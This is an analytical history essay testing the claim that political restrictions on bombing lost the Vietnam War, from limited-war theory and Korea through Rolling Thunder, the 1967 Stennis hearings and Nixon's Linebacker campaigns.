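# The claim that political restrictions lost the Vietnam War, the rejection of limited war that followed, and AI planners meant to accept restraint

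## What limited war is and what the complaint about Vietnam claims

In the Vietnam War, communist North Vietnam and the Viet Cong, the insurgent force it backed in the South, fought the government of South Vietnam and its chief ally, the United States. According to Carter (2015), in *The U.S. Army Before Vietnam*, the United States committed itself to an independent South Vietnam in the 1950s and fought there directly in the 1960s and early 1970s. Gao, in an essay on the war, counts 16,000 American military advisers there in 1963 and more than half a million troops by the end of Lyndon Johnson's presidency in January 1969. Washington wanted the South to survive as a separate, non-communist state and never set out to conquer the North. American forces withdrew in 1973 under a peace agreement. The war killed more than 58,000 Americans and ended in April 1975, when the North Vietnamese army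 took Saigon, the southern capital, and the South Vietnamese state ceased to exist.

Many American officers, veterans and politicians concluded that their own leaders had lost the Vietnam War by making the military fight "with one hand tied behind its back". This tied-hands argument blames the defeat on political restrictions rather than on the enemy, the ally or the strategy. A political restriction here means a limit that political leaders place on military operations for reasons other than military efficiency, such as avoiding a wider war. American generals had made much the same complaint about Korea fifteen years earlier. In both wars they were objecting to a way of using force that theorists call limited war.

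### Limits on aims, means, area and time

A limited war is one in which a state deliberately restricts its aims, its means, the area of fighting, or all three. The political scientist Robert Osgood, who did much to establish the term in the United States, describes it in his encyclopedia article *Limited War* as a war for ends far short of one state's complete submission, which the two sides fight with far less than their total resources and end by a bargain. He also records a narrower usage, a local war without nuclear weapons.

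The word "deliberately" matters in the first definition because war can also be limited by a lack of means. Osgood attributes much of the restraint of eighteenth-century European war to poverty and technology, since kings could not raise armies large enough to destroy their neighbours. After 1945 the great powers had the means but chose to hold them back.

The Korean War (1950–1953) includes examples of most kinds of limit. President Harry Truman limited his aims by seeking a settlement that would preserve South Korea rather than the defeat of China. He limited his means by not using nuclear weapons. The area was limited too. Petraeus (1987), in *Korea, the Never-Again Club, and Indochina*, reports that American aircraft could bomb only the southern half of the bridges over the Yalu, the river between North Korea and China, and could not chase enemy planes into Manchuria, the Chinese region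 beyond it. Limits on time are less often listed, but a government can also fix how long an attack lasts or order a pause in it. In 1954, when Washington considered bombing to rescue a French garrison in Indochina, the Air Force chief of staff, Nathan Twining, opposed anything beyond a single strike.

A war can be limited in one of these respects and nearly unlimited in another. By Gao's figures, the United States dropped more than 7 million tons of bombs in the Vietnam War, about twice what the Allies dropped on Germany and Japan in the Second World War. A war can also be limited for some participants but not others. Osgood calls Korea limited from the American and Chinese standpoints but virtually total for the two Korean governments, which were each fighting for their existence. The same imbalance existed in Vietnam, and it matters because a government with everything at stake may endure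 a great deal of pressure before it gives in.

### From nuclear weapons to gradualism

In the 1950s the Eisenhower administration planned to prevent more wars like Korea by threatening nuclear retaliation against small attacks as well as large ones, a policy called massive retaliation. Kilgour and Zagare trace most modern thinking about limiting conflict to a group of theorists, including Osgood and Henry Kissinger, who disliked this policy. They argued, roughly, that once the Soviet Union could strike back with nuclear weapons, an American threat to start a nuclear war over a distant border became hard to believe. Communist states might therefore risk small wars, and an America with few conventional forces would have to choose between defeat and nuclear war. The theorists concluded that the United States needed forces for small wars and limits that would keep those wars small. It would also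 have to keep diplomatic channels open and probably accept an outcome short of clear-cut victory. President John F. Kennedy and his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, adopted this view in 1961 under the name of flexible and controlled response.

Osgood's 1957 book, as summarized in Rosen's *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War* (1982), also applied the theory to command. It argued that if a war has a political object and will end in negotiation, political leaders must direct the fighting closely and must not let the needs of the battlefield override policy. Osgood expected Americans to dislike such wars but thought they should fight them that way regardless.

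Thomas Schelling, an economist who had worked as a trade negotiator, reached a similar view through bargaining theory. Slaughter's *Introduction to the Veritas Paperback Edition* of his *Arms and Influence* summarises him as saying that governments in earlier great wars treated military action as an alternative to bargaining. When victory in a great war is hard to tell apart from cataclysm, military action becomes a way of bargaining. The enemy then responds less to the damage already done than to the damage still to come. A bombing raid works as a message about the next raid, and a government that destroys everything on the first day has nothing left to threaten.

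That thought leads to gradualism, which means raising military pressure in small steps in the hope that the enemy will give in before full force is used. *Airpower and Gradual Escalation* (Huggins 2000), an Air Force major's thesis, derives gradualism from Schelling's idea of compellence, the use of threats and force to make an opponent do something. Huggins argues that Schelling's ideal compellent campaign is graduated. The attacker strikes lightly, states his demand, waits for an answer, and strikes harder if none comes. Huggins thinks this can work only if the two sides are really communicating, diplomats and commanders coordinate, and the attacker knows his opponent very well. Most officers, however, learn to hit the enemy with everything available at the outset. The doctrine of decisive force (enough strength from the start to reach the objective quickly) grew out of that training.

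It is uncertain how much Schelling personally shaped the bombing of North Vietnam. History News Network's *Nobel laureate Thomas Schelling's little-known role in the Vietnam War* gives him a crucial part in it. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* reports that he advised John McNaughton, an assistant secretary of defense, on the 1965 campaign, but that the extent of his role remains unclear.

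Rosen's reading of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, is better evidence about the ideas than about the man. He finds that in 1961 and 1962 American leaders mostly discussed how to beat guerrillas, including details such as night patrols and the misuse of air power. They talked about signals when they considered escalating. In October 1961 General Maxwell Taylor proposed sending 6,000 to 8,000 combat troops, mainly to show commitment. McNamara objected, largely because so small a force would not convince the other side. By 1964 the South was close to collapse, and McNamara had estimated that it would take 208,000 men to make a difference. Johnson was unwilling to lose the country or to send that many, and Rosen argues that signals let him put off the choice without committing much. Rosen also thinks the theory neglected the fighting itself. Taylor's role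 makes it hard to describe gradualism as something civilians simply imposed on soldiers.

### Korea and "never again"

North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. United Nations forces, most of them American, drove the invaders back under General Douglas MacArthur. At his urging, they then advanced through North Korea toward the Chinese border. China sent its army in that October, and the war settled into a stalemate near the old dividing line.

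MacArthur wanted to widen the war. His *Farewell Address to Congress* (1951) called for a tighter economic blockade of China, a naval blockade of its coast, free air reconnaissance over the coast and Manchuria, and support for operations against the mainland's communist government by the Chinese Nationalist forces on Formosa, now Taiwan. He also wanted to destroy the enemy bases north of the Yalu. Without these measures or large reinforcements, he said, his position "forbade victory". He answered the objection that such steps might bring a general war by arguing that China was already fighting with all the strength it could commit, and that the Soviet Union would strike when it judged the balance favourable, whatever the Americans did in Korea.

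Truman had taken the opposite view eight days earlier in his *Report to the American People on Korea* (1951). He said that bombing Manchuria and China would run a very grave risk of starting the general war that the fighting in Korea was meant to prevent.

By then Truman had dismissed MacArthur. In December 1950 he had ordered officials to clear public statements on military and foreign policy with Washington first, but MacArthur kept making his own. On 5 April 1951, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Joseph Martin, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, read out a letter in which MacArthur argued for expanding the war and wrote, "There is no substitute for victory", a line he later repeated to Congress almost word for word. In his statement of dismissal (Truman Library, 1951), Truman praised full debate on policy and insisted that the government's policies and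 directives must govern its commanders, but he did not discuss whether bombing Manchuria would have worked.

Petraeus finds that every general who directed the Korean War except Matthew Ridgway echoed MacArthur's calls for a military victory. Vice Admiral Turner Joy, who negotiated for the United Nations side, wrote that the limits had encouraged the enemy to go on fighting and had worn down support at home. Petraeus borrows the label "absolutists" for officers who thought such limits foolish and "pragmatists" for those who accepted them as necessary. He finds that both groups opposed another limited land war in Asia. The absolutists did not want to fight under restrictions again, while the pragmatists worried that Eisenhower's reliance on nuclear weapons had left too few conventional troops and that Europe needed them more. Both groups doubted that the public would tolerate such a war. Journalists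 called the officers who opposed it most strongly the Never-Again Club, apparently after General Mark Clark's warning in 1954 against being "mousetrapped" into another defensive war in Korea.

That year their view was applied to Indochina, where the Viet Minh, the communist-led army fighting French rule, had surrounded a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, in northern Vietnam. Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, favoured an American air strike with up to 300 aircraft. Ridgway, by now the Army's chief of staff, flatly opposed it. In a paper from early April, the Army argued that air and naval forces alone could not guarantee victory, that atomic weapons would not reduce the number of ground troops required, and that winning would take the equivalent of seven to twelve American divisions. Eisenhower did not intervene, but Petraeus does not think anyone can say how much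 the Army's doubts influenced that decision, since Congress wanted allies to take part and Britain refused.

The Never-Again Club and the tied-hands argument are different positions, though they share a grievance. The club's rule was to stay out of Southeast Asia unless the country would fight all-out. The Army paper implies that even unrestricted bombing would have failed, which counts against the later complaint, at least about air power.

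### Four claims in one complaint

"They tied our hands" usually carries four claims at once, and MacArthur's speech already held an early form of each.

1. The restrictions were severe: they kept American forces from doing things of real military importance.
2. If leaders had lifted the restrictions, the United States would have won.
3. The added risk, above all of war with China or the Soviet Union, was worth taking.
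4. Therefore political leaders should not restrict operations once a war has begun.

People who argue for the first claim often write as if the other three came with it. They don't.

Orders and target lists can settle much of the first claim, and the limits on bombing the North were extensive. The second claim is a counterfactual about what would have happened without those limits, so it also depends on facts about the enemy and the ally. If the war depended on the ground fighting in the South and on whether the Saigon government could hold its own country, lifting the restrictions on bombing the North might have changed little, even if they were as tight as the pilots said. The Army's 1954 estimate supports this view but doesn't prove it, because it predates the North Vietnamese state with its depots and railways. Joy's argument supports the opposite view, that restraint itself may have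 encouraged the enemy to wait. "Won" could also mean either forcing Hanoi, the northern capital, to sign an agreement or leaving a South Vietnam able to survive after the Americans left, which is a much higher standard.

Even if the second claim is true and heavier attacks would have won, they might not have been worth the risk. In 1950 the advance toward the Yalu seemed to be completing a victory, but it brought China into the Korean War. MacArthur's argument that China had nothing further to commit had some force in 1951, but less in Vietnam, where China had kept its armies out of the ground battle. Judging the third claim also requires deciding how large a risk of a wider war, perhaps a nuclear one, South Vietnam was worth. Officers can estimate part of that risk, but how much to accept is a political question.

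The fourth claim is a general rule, and one war cannot establish it. If Johnson chose his limits badly, and if the risk he feared was small, the natural lesson is to choose limits better. The next war may carry a different risk. Huggins offers the 1999 NATO bombing of Yugoslavia as an example of a graduated campaign that succeeded under alliance politics. Even MacArthur did not fully accept the rule. When China entered the Korean War, he complained that Washington had failed to make the new political decisions that a new war required, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that leaders should stand aside once the fighting starts.

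Unlike the other three claims, the fourth also concerns who has the right to decide. Truman had the authority to forbid the bombing of Manchuria even if he was wrong about the Soviet Union, and MacArthur owed obedience even if he was right about the bombing. *Weinberger-Powell and Transformation* (Abonadi, 2006) traces the "never again" view into the Weinberger Doctrine of 1984, a set of six tests for going to war that emphasizes a choice leaders make before any shooting starts.

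## The dispute over bombing limits during the war, 1965–1968

American admirals and generals made the tied-hands argument to Congress in the summer of 1967, while the bombing they were complaining about was still going on. That campaign, Rolling Thunder, ran against North Vietnam from March 1965 until Johnson stopped it on 31 October 1968. McNamara gave it three purposes: to make it harder for Hanoi to send men and supplies south and force it to use more resources doing so, to raise morale in South Vietnam, and to show Hanoi's leaders that they would suffer for continuing the war.

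### What pilots could not bomb

Parks, in *Rolling Thunder and the Law of War*, gives an unusually exact account of the limits. Hays Parks lectured on the law of war at American staff colleges and thought the limits were a serious mistake. The main geographic limits were:

- around Hanoi, a restricted circle with a radius of 30 miles and, inside it, a prohibited circle of 10 miles;
- around Haiphong, the country's main port, circles of 10 and 4 miles;
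- along the Chinese border, a buffer strip 25 to 30 miles deep.

Pilots needed White House approval for each target inside the circles. The White House gave approval less often for targets in the inner circles, and approval there never covered a repeat strike. Dikes, dams, hydroelectric plants and fishing boats were off limits everywhere. Johnson also refused throughout to let the Navy mine Haiphong harbour.

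The rules on surface-to-air missiles angered pilots most directly. American reconnaissance found the first missile sites in April 1965, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked to bomb them. According to General William Westmoreland, who commanded in South Vietnam, McNaughton scoffed at the idea that Hanoi would fire the missiles and called them a Russian political ploy. A missile shot down an American plane on 24 July. Johnson then allowed attacks on sites that were firing, but only in the southern part of North Vietnam, and he never approved an attack on the whole missile system.

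President Johnson and a few advisers chose targets at a weekly White House lunch. A one-page sheet for each target listed its military value, the risk to American aircraft, the likely civilian casualties and the danger to foreigners. The guests graded the targets, someone averaged the grades, and Johnson made the final choice. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, attended about three of these lunches a quarter. When Johnson approved strikes on the fuel depots at Hanoi and Haiphong in June 1966, the White House also required clear weather, experienced pilots and a single line of approach that avoided populated areas.

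Critics of the limits have relied heavily on one statistic from 1966. According to the Senate Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967), American aircraft struck only 22 of the 242 fixed targets on the Joint Chiefs' list that year, and less than one percent of sorties (single flights by single aircraft) went against them. Most of the rest patrolled roads and railways for trucks and trains. The small number of targets struck does show that the limits were severe, but the small share of sorties is weaker evidence. Parks counts about 1,000 sorties against those 22 targets, out of 106,000. At that rate, striking every target on the list once would have taken about 11,000 sorties, or a tenth of the year's flying, so a small share would be expected even in a much freer campaign.

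### Why Johnson held back

Johnson mainly feared that China would enter the war, as it had in Korea. Drake, an Air Force major who disliked the bombing rules, accepts in the thesis *The Rules of Defeat* (1992) that this fear was behind them. McNamara gave the fullest statement of the reasoning in a draft memorandum of June 1967, quoted at length in *Pentagon Papers Part IV C 7 b*. He believed that Hanoi would not settle while it thought it could win in the South, unless the bombing threatened to topple its government. He also believed that bombing heavy enough to do that would mean war with China and the Soviet Union. If both beliefs were right, no amount of bombing could force a settlement without causing that wider war, and the Joint Chiefs' programme made sense only if at least one belief was wrong.

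Johnson also had domestic reasons for limiting the bombing. He wanted money and attention for the Great Society, his programme of social reform, and he worried about how voters would react to the world's strongest power flattening a small country. Drake reports that Johnson asked in 1966 how long it would take 500,000 angry Americans to climb the White House wall and lynch him if he bombed and blockaded Hanoi and Haiphong. Parks thinks the domestic programme explains Johnson's restraint better than fear of China does, and he doubts that a wider war was a real danger after 1965. But he relies on American documents, which can't establish what Beijing would have done. Historians have since been able to use Chinese records on that question.

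One incident during the campaign supports either view. On 21 August 1967, soon after Johnson first allowed strikes in the strip along the Chinese border, Chinese fighters shot down two American planes that had strayed into China. Officials had feared such an incident for two years. China paraded a captured airman at a mass meeting but did not enter the war.

Johnson's aides also tried to reduce the danger by telling Moscow about some of the limits. In *McNamara in '67*, Osnos quotes the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, as writing that people around the president had privately assured him that Johnson had ruled out invading the North or using tactical nuclear weapons. Such assurances make a wider war less likely, but they also reveal to an enemy's ally which attacks the enemy doesn't need to prepare for.

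### What the Joint Chiefs asked for

The chiefs wanted to destroy 94 fixed targets in North Vietnam, most of them in the northeast, in about twelve weeks. They would attack roads and railways south of the 20th parallel for the first two weeks and the links with China for the next six. They would then spend two weeks mining Haiphong and attacking other ports and supply dumps, and the last two attacking industry outside populated areas. North Vietnam made few weapons of its own, so the chiefs planned to attack the flow of Chinese and Soviet supplies through the country. Drake adds that they expected the damage to bring its leaders to negotiate.

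Sources differ on when this plan appeared. Drake dates it to the spring of 1964, and The New York Times, reporting on the Pentagon Papers, mentions a target list from that May, before any open American attack on the North. The Senate subcommittee says the chiefs recommended the 94 targets in early 1965. The chiefs probably began the list in 1964 and put it forward in 1965.

The plan itself left out government offices and, on White House instructions, targets in population centres. So the chiefs and the White House disagreed mainly about how fast to bomb and how much of the supply system to hit.

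The chiefs also wanted Johnson to call up the reserves, since the war was using up the regular units kept ready for Europe and other emergencies. Military and civilian leaders disagreed less about this than about the bombing. McNamara recommended a call-up in July 1965, along with a tax increase to pay for the war, but Johnson sent the troops without approving either.

By June 1967 the civilians were divided about the bombing too. McNamara's memorandum set out three options, and the replies did not follow service lines:

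| Who | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs | Escalate in the north, including against the ports |
| McNamara, his deputy and the Navy secretary | Concentrate on supply routes south of the 20th parallel |
| Harold Brown, the Air Force secretary | Continue roughly as before, with some changes of target |
| Director of the CIA | No recommendation; no option would weaken Hanoi's resolve or cut supplies enough to matter in the South |

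Brown argued for bombing in the north by comparing supplies moving down a network of roads to heat spreading through a material, where interference close to the source has more effect than the same interference farther along. If the northern attacks stopped, he argued, the flow of supplies past the 20th parallel could easily increase by more than the extra bombing in the south could offset. In July Johnson took the middle course and continued the bombing much as before.

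That same month, Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, asked McNamara to close Haiphong, abolish the inner circle around Hanoi, and shrink the outer one to 10 miles. Even he proposed keeping the border strip and the protection for populated areas.

### The Stennis hearings

Senator John Stennis of Mississippi chaired the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee, which opened hearings on the air war on 9 August 1967. The Pentagon Papers analysts thought the subcommittee's members had set out to defeat McNamara. The analysts are not neutral, since McNamara had commissioned their study and they mock Sharp's cables at several points, but they make a good case that the hearings themselves changed policy. As the first session opened, the administration approved sixteen more targets, six of them inside the inner Hanoi circle and ten in the border strip. Two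 days later American planes knocked down two spans of the railway bridge at Hanoi.

The subcommittee heard McNamara and ten officers, including Sharp and all the Joint Chiefs. The officers had to argue both that the bombing was doing a great deal of good and that the limits had kept it from doing much more. On the first point, General John McConnell, the Air Force chief of staff, said that without the bombing Hanoi could have nearly doubled the communist forces in the South. The United States might then have needed 800,000 more troops. The subcommittee's report puts the extra cost at $11 billion and the Pentagon Papers at $75 billion, a gap that casts doubt on the estimate. On the second point, every officer who was asked said that fewer Americans would probably have died in the South if the bombing had been less restricted. They all called closing Haiphong the most important single step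 still available in the North.

They also blamed gradualism for giving Hanoi time to build strong defences. Newspaper figures reproduced by Rolling Thunder Remembered, a veteran's day-by-day history, show that North Vietnam went from 50 missile sites to 100 in the year to September 1967. By then the United States had lost 666 aircraft over the North. Missiles accounted for only about a tenth of those losses, but Parks points out that they also forced pilots down from 25,000 feet or more to between 12,000 and 15,000, where guns could reach them. The delay in attacking the sites therefore probably led to the loss of more planes than the missiles themselves hit.

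In his testimony on 25 August, McNamara argued that his critics wanted bombing either to break Hanoi's will or to cut off supplies to the South, and that it could do neither.

On North Vietnam's will to fight, he said that it was a poor farming country whose people were used to hardship and did not depend on cities or factories. American aircraft had already knocked out about 85 percent of its electric generating capacity, but some 2,000 diesel generators were supplying the electricity the war effort needed. He saw no sign that its leaders could be "bombed to the negotiating table". He thought their willingness to keep fighting depended on how the ground war in the South was going.

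His argument about supplies was mostly arithmetic:

- Communist forces in the South needed about 15 tons a day from outside.
- North Vietnam imported about 5,800 tons a day, mostly through Haiphong, and could handle about 14,000.
- With every port closed, it could still bring in about 8,400 tons a day by road, rail and river.
- If bombing halved that, about 4,200 tons a day would remain, or roughly 70 percent of existing imports.

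Sharp told the senators that he had seen studies of this kind and "frankly" did not believe them, but the senators printed no rival figures from him. The subcommittee replied more persuasively that Hanoi also had to supply troops in the border zone between the two Vietnams and thousands of anti-aircraft guns. Harold Brown's figures from that summer allow a rough check. He estimated that air defence used about 28,000 tons of missiles, shells and jet fuel a month, or a little over 900 tons a day. That is far more than 15 tons, but well within the 4,200 that McNamara thought would still get through. Closing the port would have reduced supplies to the rest of the economy, and probably to the air defences, but the army in the South would still have had enough.

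The calculation assumed that the communists would keep fighting as they had in 1967, in small actions that used few supplies. It would not have held for a large conventional offensive like the one Hanoi launched in 1972, when Richard Nixon did mine Haiphong.

The officers' best evidence on supplies came from a four-day bombing pause in February 1967, when Hanoi moved south supplies that would normally have taken at least 38 days to move under attack. This showed that bombing slowed traffic, as McNamara agreed, but it gave no reason to think that heavier bombing could have cut the flow below a few truckloads a day.

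McNamara also tried to show that few important targets were left. He said the Joint Chiefs had recommended 359 of the 427 targets on the current list, and the administration had approved 302 of those. Of the remaining 57, he said, the chiefs themselves saw little value in seven, nine were minor fuel stores, and 25 were lesser targets in populated and heavily defended areas. The others included ports, airfields and targets near China. Time magazine predicted that his testimony would encourage neither those who wanted to escalate nor those who wanted to stop.

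### The report of 31 August

The subcommittee sided with the officers on almost every point. Its members blamed the campaign's disappointing results on "overly restrictive controls, limitations, and the doctrine of 'gradualism'". They wrote that civilians had overruled the military's unanimous advice and so "shackled the true potential of airpower". They wanted the port of Haiphong closed and every militarily significant target hit.

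The senators had two incompatible forecasts of whether heavier bombing would work and very little evidence to test them. They relied on rank and experience, deferring to "the unanimous weight of professional military judgment". That is a reasonable way to choose between experts on how to hit a bridge, but less so for predicting how Hanoi would respond to a closed port. The CIA and the American ambassador in Saigon also had views on Hanoi's likely response, and in June both had doubted that bombing could break its will or cut off its supplies.

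The senators were more careful about who should decide bombing policy than later uses of their report suggest. They endorsed civilian control and rejected indiscriminate bombing of civilians. They called the possible Soviet or Chinese reaction to closing Haiphong "a serious and legitimate question", and objected only to McNamara calling the port militarily unimportant because of that risk. They wanted military advice to carry more weight "unless policy reasons to the contrary exist", and Johnson thought such reasons did exist. *Stennis Slams McNamara* (2012), a shortened version of the report in Air & Space Forces Magazine, keeps the "unless" clause but omits the passages on civilian control and on the risk at Haiphong.

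Johnson gave the chiefs much of what they wanted. On 1 September he told reporters that his advisers did not disagree, and in the following months he approved most of the 57 targets. Wheeler became a regular guest at the Tuesday lunch. In October American planes attacked Phuc Yen, the main North Vietnamese fighter base, which the chiefs had been asking to hit for two years. McNamara, whose advice Johnson was now overruling, left office in February 1968.

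By the end of 1967 the bombing limits were much looser than in 1966, but the war had not shifted in the United States' favor. This is only weak evidence against the claim that the limits lost the war, because the port of Haiphong stayed open, Hanoi had already had more than two years to prepare, and the autumn monsoon cut sorties from 11,634 in August to 8,540 in September. Drake, who thought the rules made the campaign "terribly inefficient", concludes that no available evidence can prove or disprove that it would have succeeded without them.

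### Stricter than the law required

Many officers later assumed that the limits came from international law. Parks wrote his 1982 article partly because he kept finding Vietnam-era restrictions copied into new war plans in the belief that the law required them. He argues that, except for the ban on attacking coastal fishing boats, the restrictions had little basis in international law. McNamara's general counsel had cleared all 94 targets as lawful.

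Parks's central point is that Johnson's officials held the bombing to a stricter standard for civilian deaths than the law required. The law forbade attacking civilians as such and causing excessive civilian casualties in attacks on military targets, and he says excess was measured over a whole campaign. Johnson's officials first asked commanders to minimize civilian casualties, then came to approve only targets where they expected very few, and they judged each target separately. McNamara's staff also raised the chiefs' casualty estimates by adding people who worked inside a target, such as rail yard workers, though in Parks's view the law did not protect them while they were there.

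Parks adds that defenders also have duties. North Vietnam stored fuel drums along its dikes and placed guns in villages and hospital grounds. He holds the North Vietnamese government responsible for the resulting civilian deaths and faults the US government for not saying so publicly.

All this makes a strong case that the limits were a political choice, but it doesn't show that the choice was wrong. A government may want fewer civilian deaths than the law permits, or may think that a lawful strike near the Chinese border is reckless. Parks goes further and writes that Rolling Thunder would "undoubtedly" have ended favourably if the White House had taken and followed legal advice. His legal argument doesn't support that claim, because lawyers could have told Johnson that he was allowed to bomb Haiphong, but not how Hanoi would respond.

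### How united the chiefs were

The senators' account of a military overruled by amateurs assumes that the military was unanimous, which two historians have disputed. Robert Buzzanco, in *Masters of War* (1996), argues that many senior officers doubted from the start that the United States could win in Vietnam, and that the services disagreed about how to fight there. He says some commanders later asked for reinforcements and reserve call-ups that they expected Johnson to refuse, so that civilians would be blamed. H. R. McMaster, an Army officer, argues in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997) that the chiefs thought gradualism was mistaken but did not press their objections. Rivalry between the services kept them from agreeing on an alternative, and they went along with half-measures in the hope of getting more later. He blames Johnson and McNamara at least as much, for misleading the public and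 shutting the chiefs out.

The official history partly supports both of them. Poole (2012), in *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968*, writes that Wheeler persuaded his colleagues to present a united front because he worried that McNamara was taking over the chiefs' work. Their split recommendations, on all subjects, fell from forty in 1965 to seven in 1966 and six in 1967. Some of the unanimity that impressed the senators was therefore a bargaining tactic. Poole also finds that General Harold Johnson, the Army chief of staff, had reservations about Westmoreland's insight and ability but never directly challenged his strategy. General Wallace Greene, the Marine commandant, kept a daily record of civilian mismanagement because he was determined that the military should not be blamed for failure. That fits Buzzanco's suspicion about motives, although Greene may simply have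 been right about the mismanagement.

The target lists show a problem similar to the one McMaster complained about. The chiefs sometimes left targets off their weekly requests, including the Phuc Yen air base, because they knew the White House would refuse them. This gave McNamara evidence against the chiefs when he told the Stennis subcommittee that nobody had pressed to bomb Phuc Yen between June 1965 and March 1966. He said this was because its fighters had not shot down any American planes. Parks finds that enemy fighters shot down four in those months, and that Sharp's command had kept the base on its own list throughout.

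The chiefs objected openly to the bombing limits when senators asked them at the 1967 hearings, but by then Rolling Thunder had been running for more than two years. McMaster's account is compatible with the tied-hands argument, since the advice the chiefs failed to press might have been good. Buzzanco's account is much harder to reconcile with it, because commanders who doubted that the war could be won at all had little reason to think wider bombing would win it.

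## The 1972 bombing and the claim that it would have won in 1965

American aircraft did little bombing of North Vietnam between November 1968 and the spring of 1972. Richard Nixon then resumed it with far fewer limits than Johnson had set, and on 27 January 1973 Hanoi signed an agreement in Paris that ended America's part in the war. Many air commanders concluded that the same bombing in 1965 would have ended the war years earlier.

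Admiral Sharp made this argument in his 1978 memoir, *Strategy for Defeat*. Clodfelter (2015), in *The Limits of Airpower or the Limits of Strategy*, quotes its preface: "Our airpower did not fail us; it was the decision makers." Sharp accepted that civilians had supreme authority, but he thought that once they had gone to war they should mostly take officers' advice on how to fight it. He had held that the war was winnable even before the 1972 bombing. Pape (1996), in *Bombing to Win*, cites his May 1969 *Reader's Digest* article, "We Could Have Won in Vietnam Long Ago". To Sharp and several generals who had run the air war, the events of 1972 looked like proof. Nixon came to agree. In 1988 he said on television that his greatest mistake as president was not Watergate but failing to bomb in 1969 as he did in December 1972.

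Hanoi did not settle during the three and a half years that Johnson bombed under tight limits, but it settled within nine months once Nixon removed most of them. The argument is that the limits therefore explain Johnson's failure, and that he could have had the same result as Nixon in 1965. This follows only if nothing else that mattered had changed in between.

### Linebacker I

On 30 March 1972 about 120,000 North Vietnamese troops invaded the South with more than 600 tanks and artillery pieces, an attack Americans call the Easter Offensive. By then Nixon had withdrawn all but about 6,000 American combat troops. The invaders soon took Quang Tri, a provincial capital near the border, and besieged the towns of Kontum and An Loc. By early May the South Vietnamese army was close to collapse.

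Nixon responded gradually at first. In a campaign called Freedom Train, aircraft struck a little farther north each week through April, while the number of B-52s in the region rose from 40 to 171. The B-52 is a heavy bomber built for nuclear war, and Johnson had kept it away from Hanoi. The campaign failed, and on 2 May Le Duc Tho, Hanoi's negotiator, told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the offensive would go on.

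Linebacker I ran from 10 May to 23 October. American forces mined Haiphong and the other ports and attacked the rail bridges to China, fuel depots, a fuel pipeline, warehouses, power plants and missile sites from the air. Laser-guided bombs, which had recently come into use, let fighters destroy a bridge with a few bombs instead of risking many aircraft in repeated raids, according to *To Hanoi and Back*, an official Air Force history (Thompson, 2000).

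Pilots still could not attack dikes, fishing boats, houseboats or foreign ships. Pape finds no evidence that steel, cement or chemical plants were on the target list, though Johnson had bombed the country's only steel mill and only cement factory in 1967. Nixon complained that commanders were not using the freedom he had given them. In May he wrote to Kissinger that the Air Force would not fly when the cloud ceiling was below 4,000 feet, and threatened to put a Navy commander in charge of strikes around Hanoi.

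The written rules did not always match what the president wanted. That winter, General John Lavelle commanded the Seventh Air Force in Saigon under rules that let his pilots attack the North's air defences only in response to hostile action. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told him to interpret them liberally, and on 3 February Nixon privately authorised attacks on missile sites whether or not anyone had fired first. Lavelle treated any radar tracking as hostile. The reporting form had no box for that, so pilots reported enemy fire that had not happened. After a sergeant noticed and wrote to his senator, Lavelle lost his command and was demoted. According to Clodfelter, who uses the White House tapes, Nixon told Kissinger that Lavelle was getting "a bad rap", then told reporters that Lavelle had exceeded his authority.

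### The October draft, Linebacker II and the January agreement

The offensive stalled over the summer, and South Vietnamese troops retook Quang Tri in September. On 8 October Tho dropped Hanoi's long-standing demand that a coalition replace the government of Nguyen Van Thieu, South Vietnam's president. He instead accepted a national council that would oversee a later election. Washington had already made a large concession in the spring by offering a cease-fire in place, which would let northern troops stay on the ground they held in the South. By 21 October Hanoi had also agreed to the last changes Nixon wanted.

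Nobody had told Thieu about the cease-fire in place. He refused to sign and demanded 69 changes. Hanoi then began to back away too, and the talks broke down in December.

Nixon responded with Linebacker II, which ran from 18 to 29 December and is often called the Christmas bombing. B-52s attacked Hanoi for the first time. They and smaller aircraft dropped about 20,000 tons of bombs on 59 targets, mostly rail yards, storage depots and missile sites, and the Air Force later assessed the damage at about a third. Staff officers in Nebraska had planned the opening raids in a hurry and sent the bombers along the same routes at the same times three nights in a row. Missiles brought down eight B-52s on those nights and fifteen by the end. Navigators had orders to release their bombs only if they were certain of the aiming point. North Vietnam counted 1,623 civilians killed, which Clodfelter calls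 incredibly low for the tonnage. By the last days North Vietnam had used up most of its missiles, and on 28 December it accepted Nixon's conditions for new talks.

The January agreement differed from the October draft in about twelve places, and Pape regards the changes as cosmetic:

| Issue | October 1972 | January 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Northern troops in the South | Stay | Stay |
| Thieu's government | Stays in office | Stays in office |
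| National council | Described as an "administrative structure" | Description deleted |
| Southern communists | Saigon would have to recognise them formally by signing | Signing procedure avoids this |
| Inspection of the cease-fire | Agreed in outline | Somewhat stronger |

Hanoi had therefore made its main concession ten weeks before the first B-52 reached the capital. Linebacker II brought Hanoi back to terms it had already accepted. It may also have reassured Thieu that Nixon would defend him, though Clodfelter calls that conjecture. This sequence of events seriously weakens the claim that eleven days of B-52 raids would have won the war in 1965.

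Some people thought Nixon had stopped the bombing too soon. Pape quotes a British adviser who believed that Hanoi would have taken any terms by late December. Pape disagrees, because the bombing had damaged the North's ability to attack much more than its ability to hold what it already had. American intelligence had estimated that communist forces could keep fighting at their September level for two more years.

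### Different aims

Clodfelter's doctoral dissertation, *Air Power and Limited War* (1987), compares Rolling Thunder, Linebacker I and Linebacker II by what each contributed to the president's political goals. He divides these goals into positive aims, which a government can achieve only by using force, and negative aims, which it can achieve only by holding force back. Political restrictions come from the negative aims.

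Johnson's positive aim was an independent, stable, non-communist South Vietnam that would last. Nixon wanted to leave, recover the American prisoners and avoid an immediate collapse. On a tape from August 1972, Nixon tells Kissinger that "South Vietnam is never going to survive anyway", and Kissinger says they need a formula that will hold things together for a year or two. The 1973 agreement met that standard but would not have met Johnson's, because it left North Vietnamese troops in the South, and they took part in its conquest two years later.

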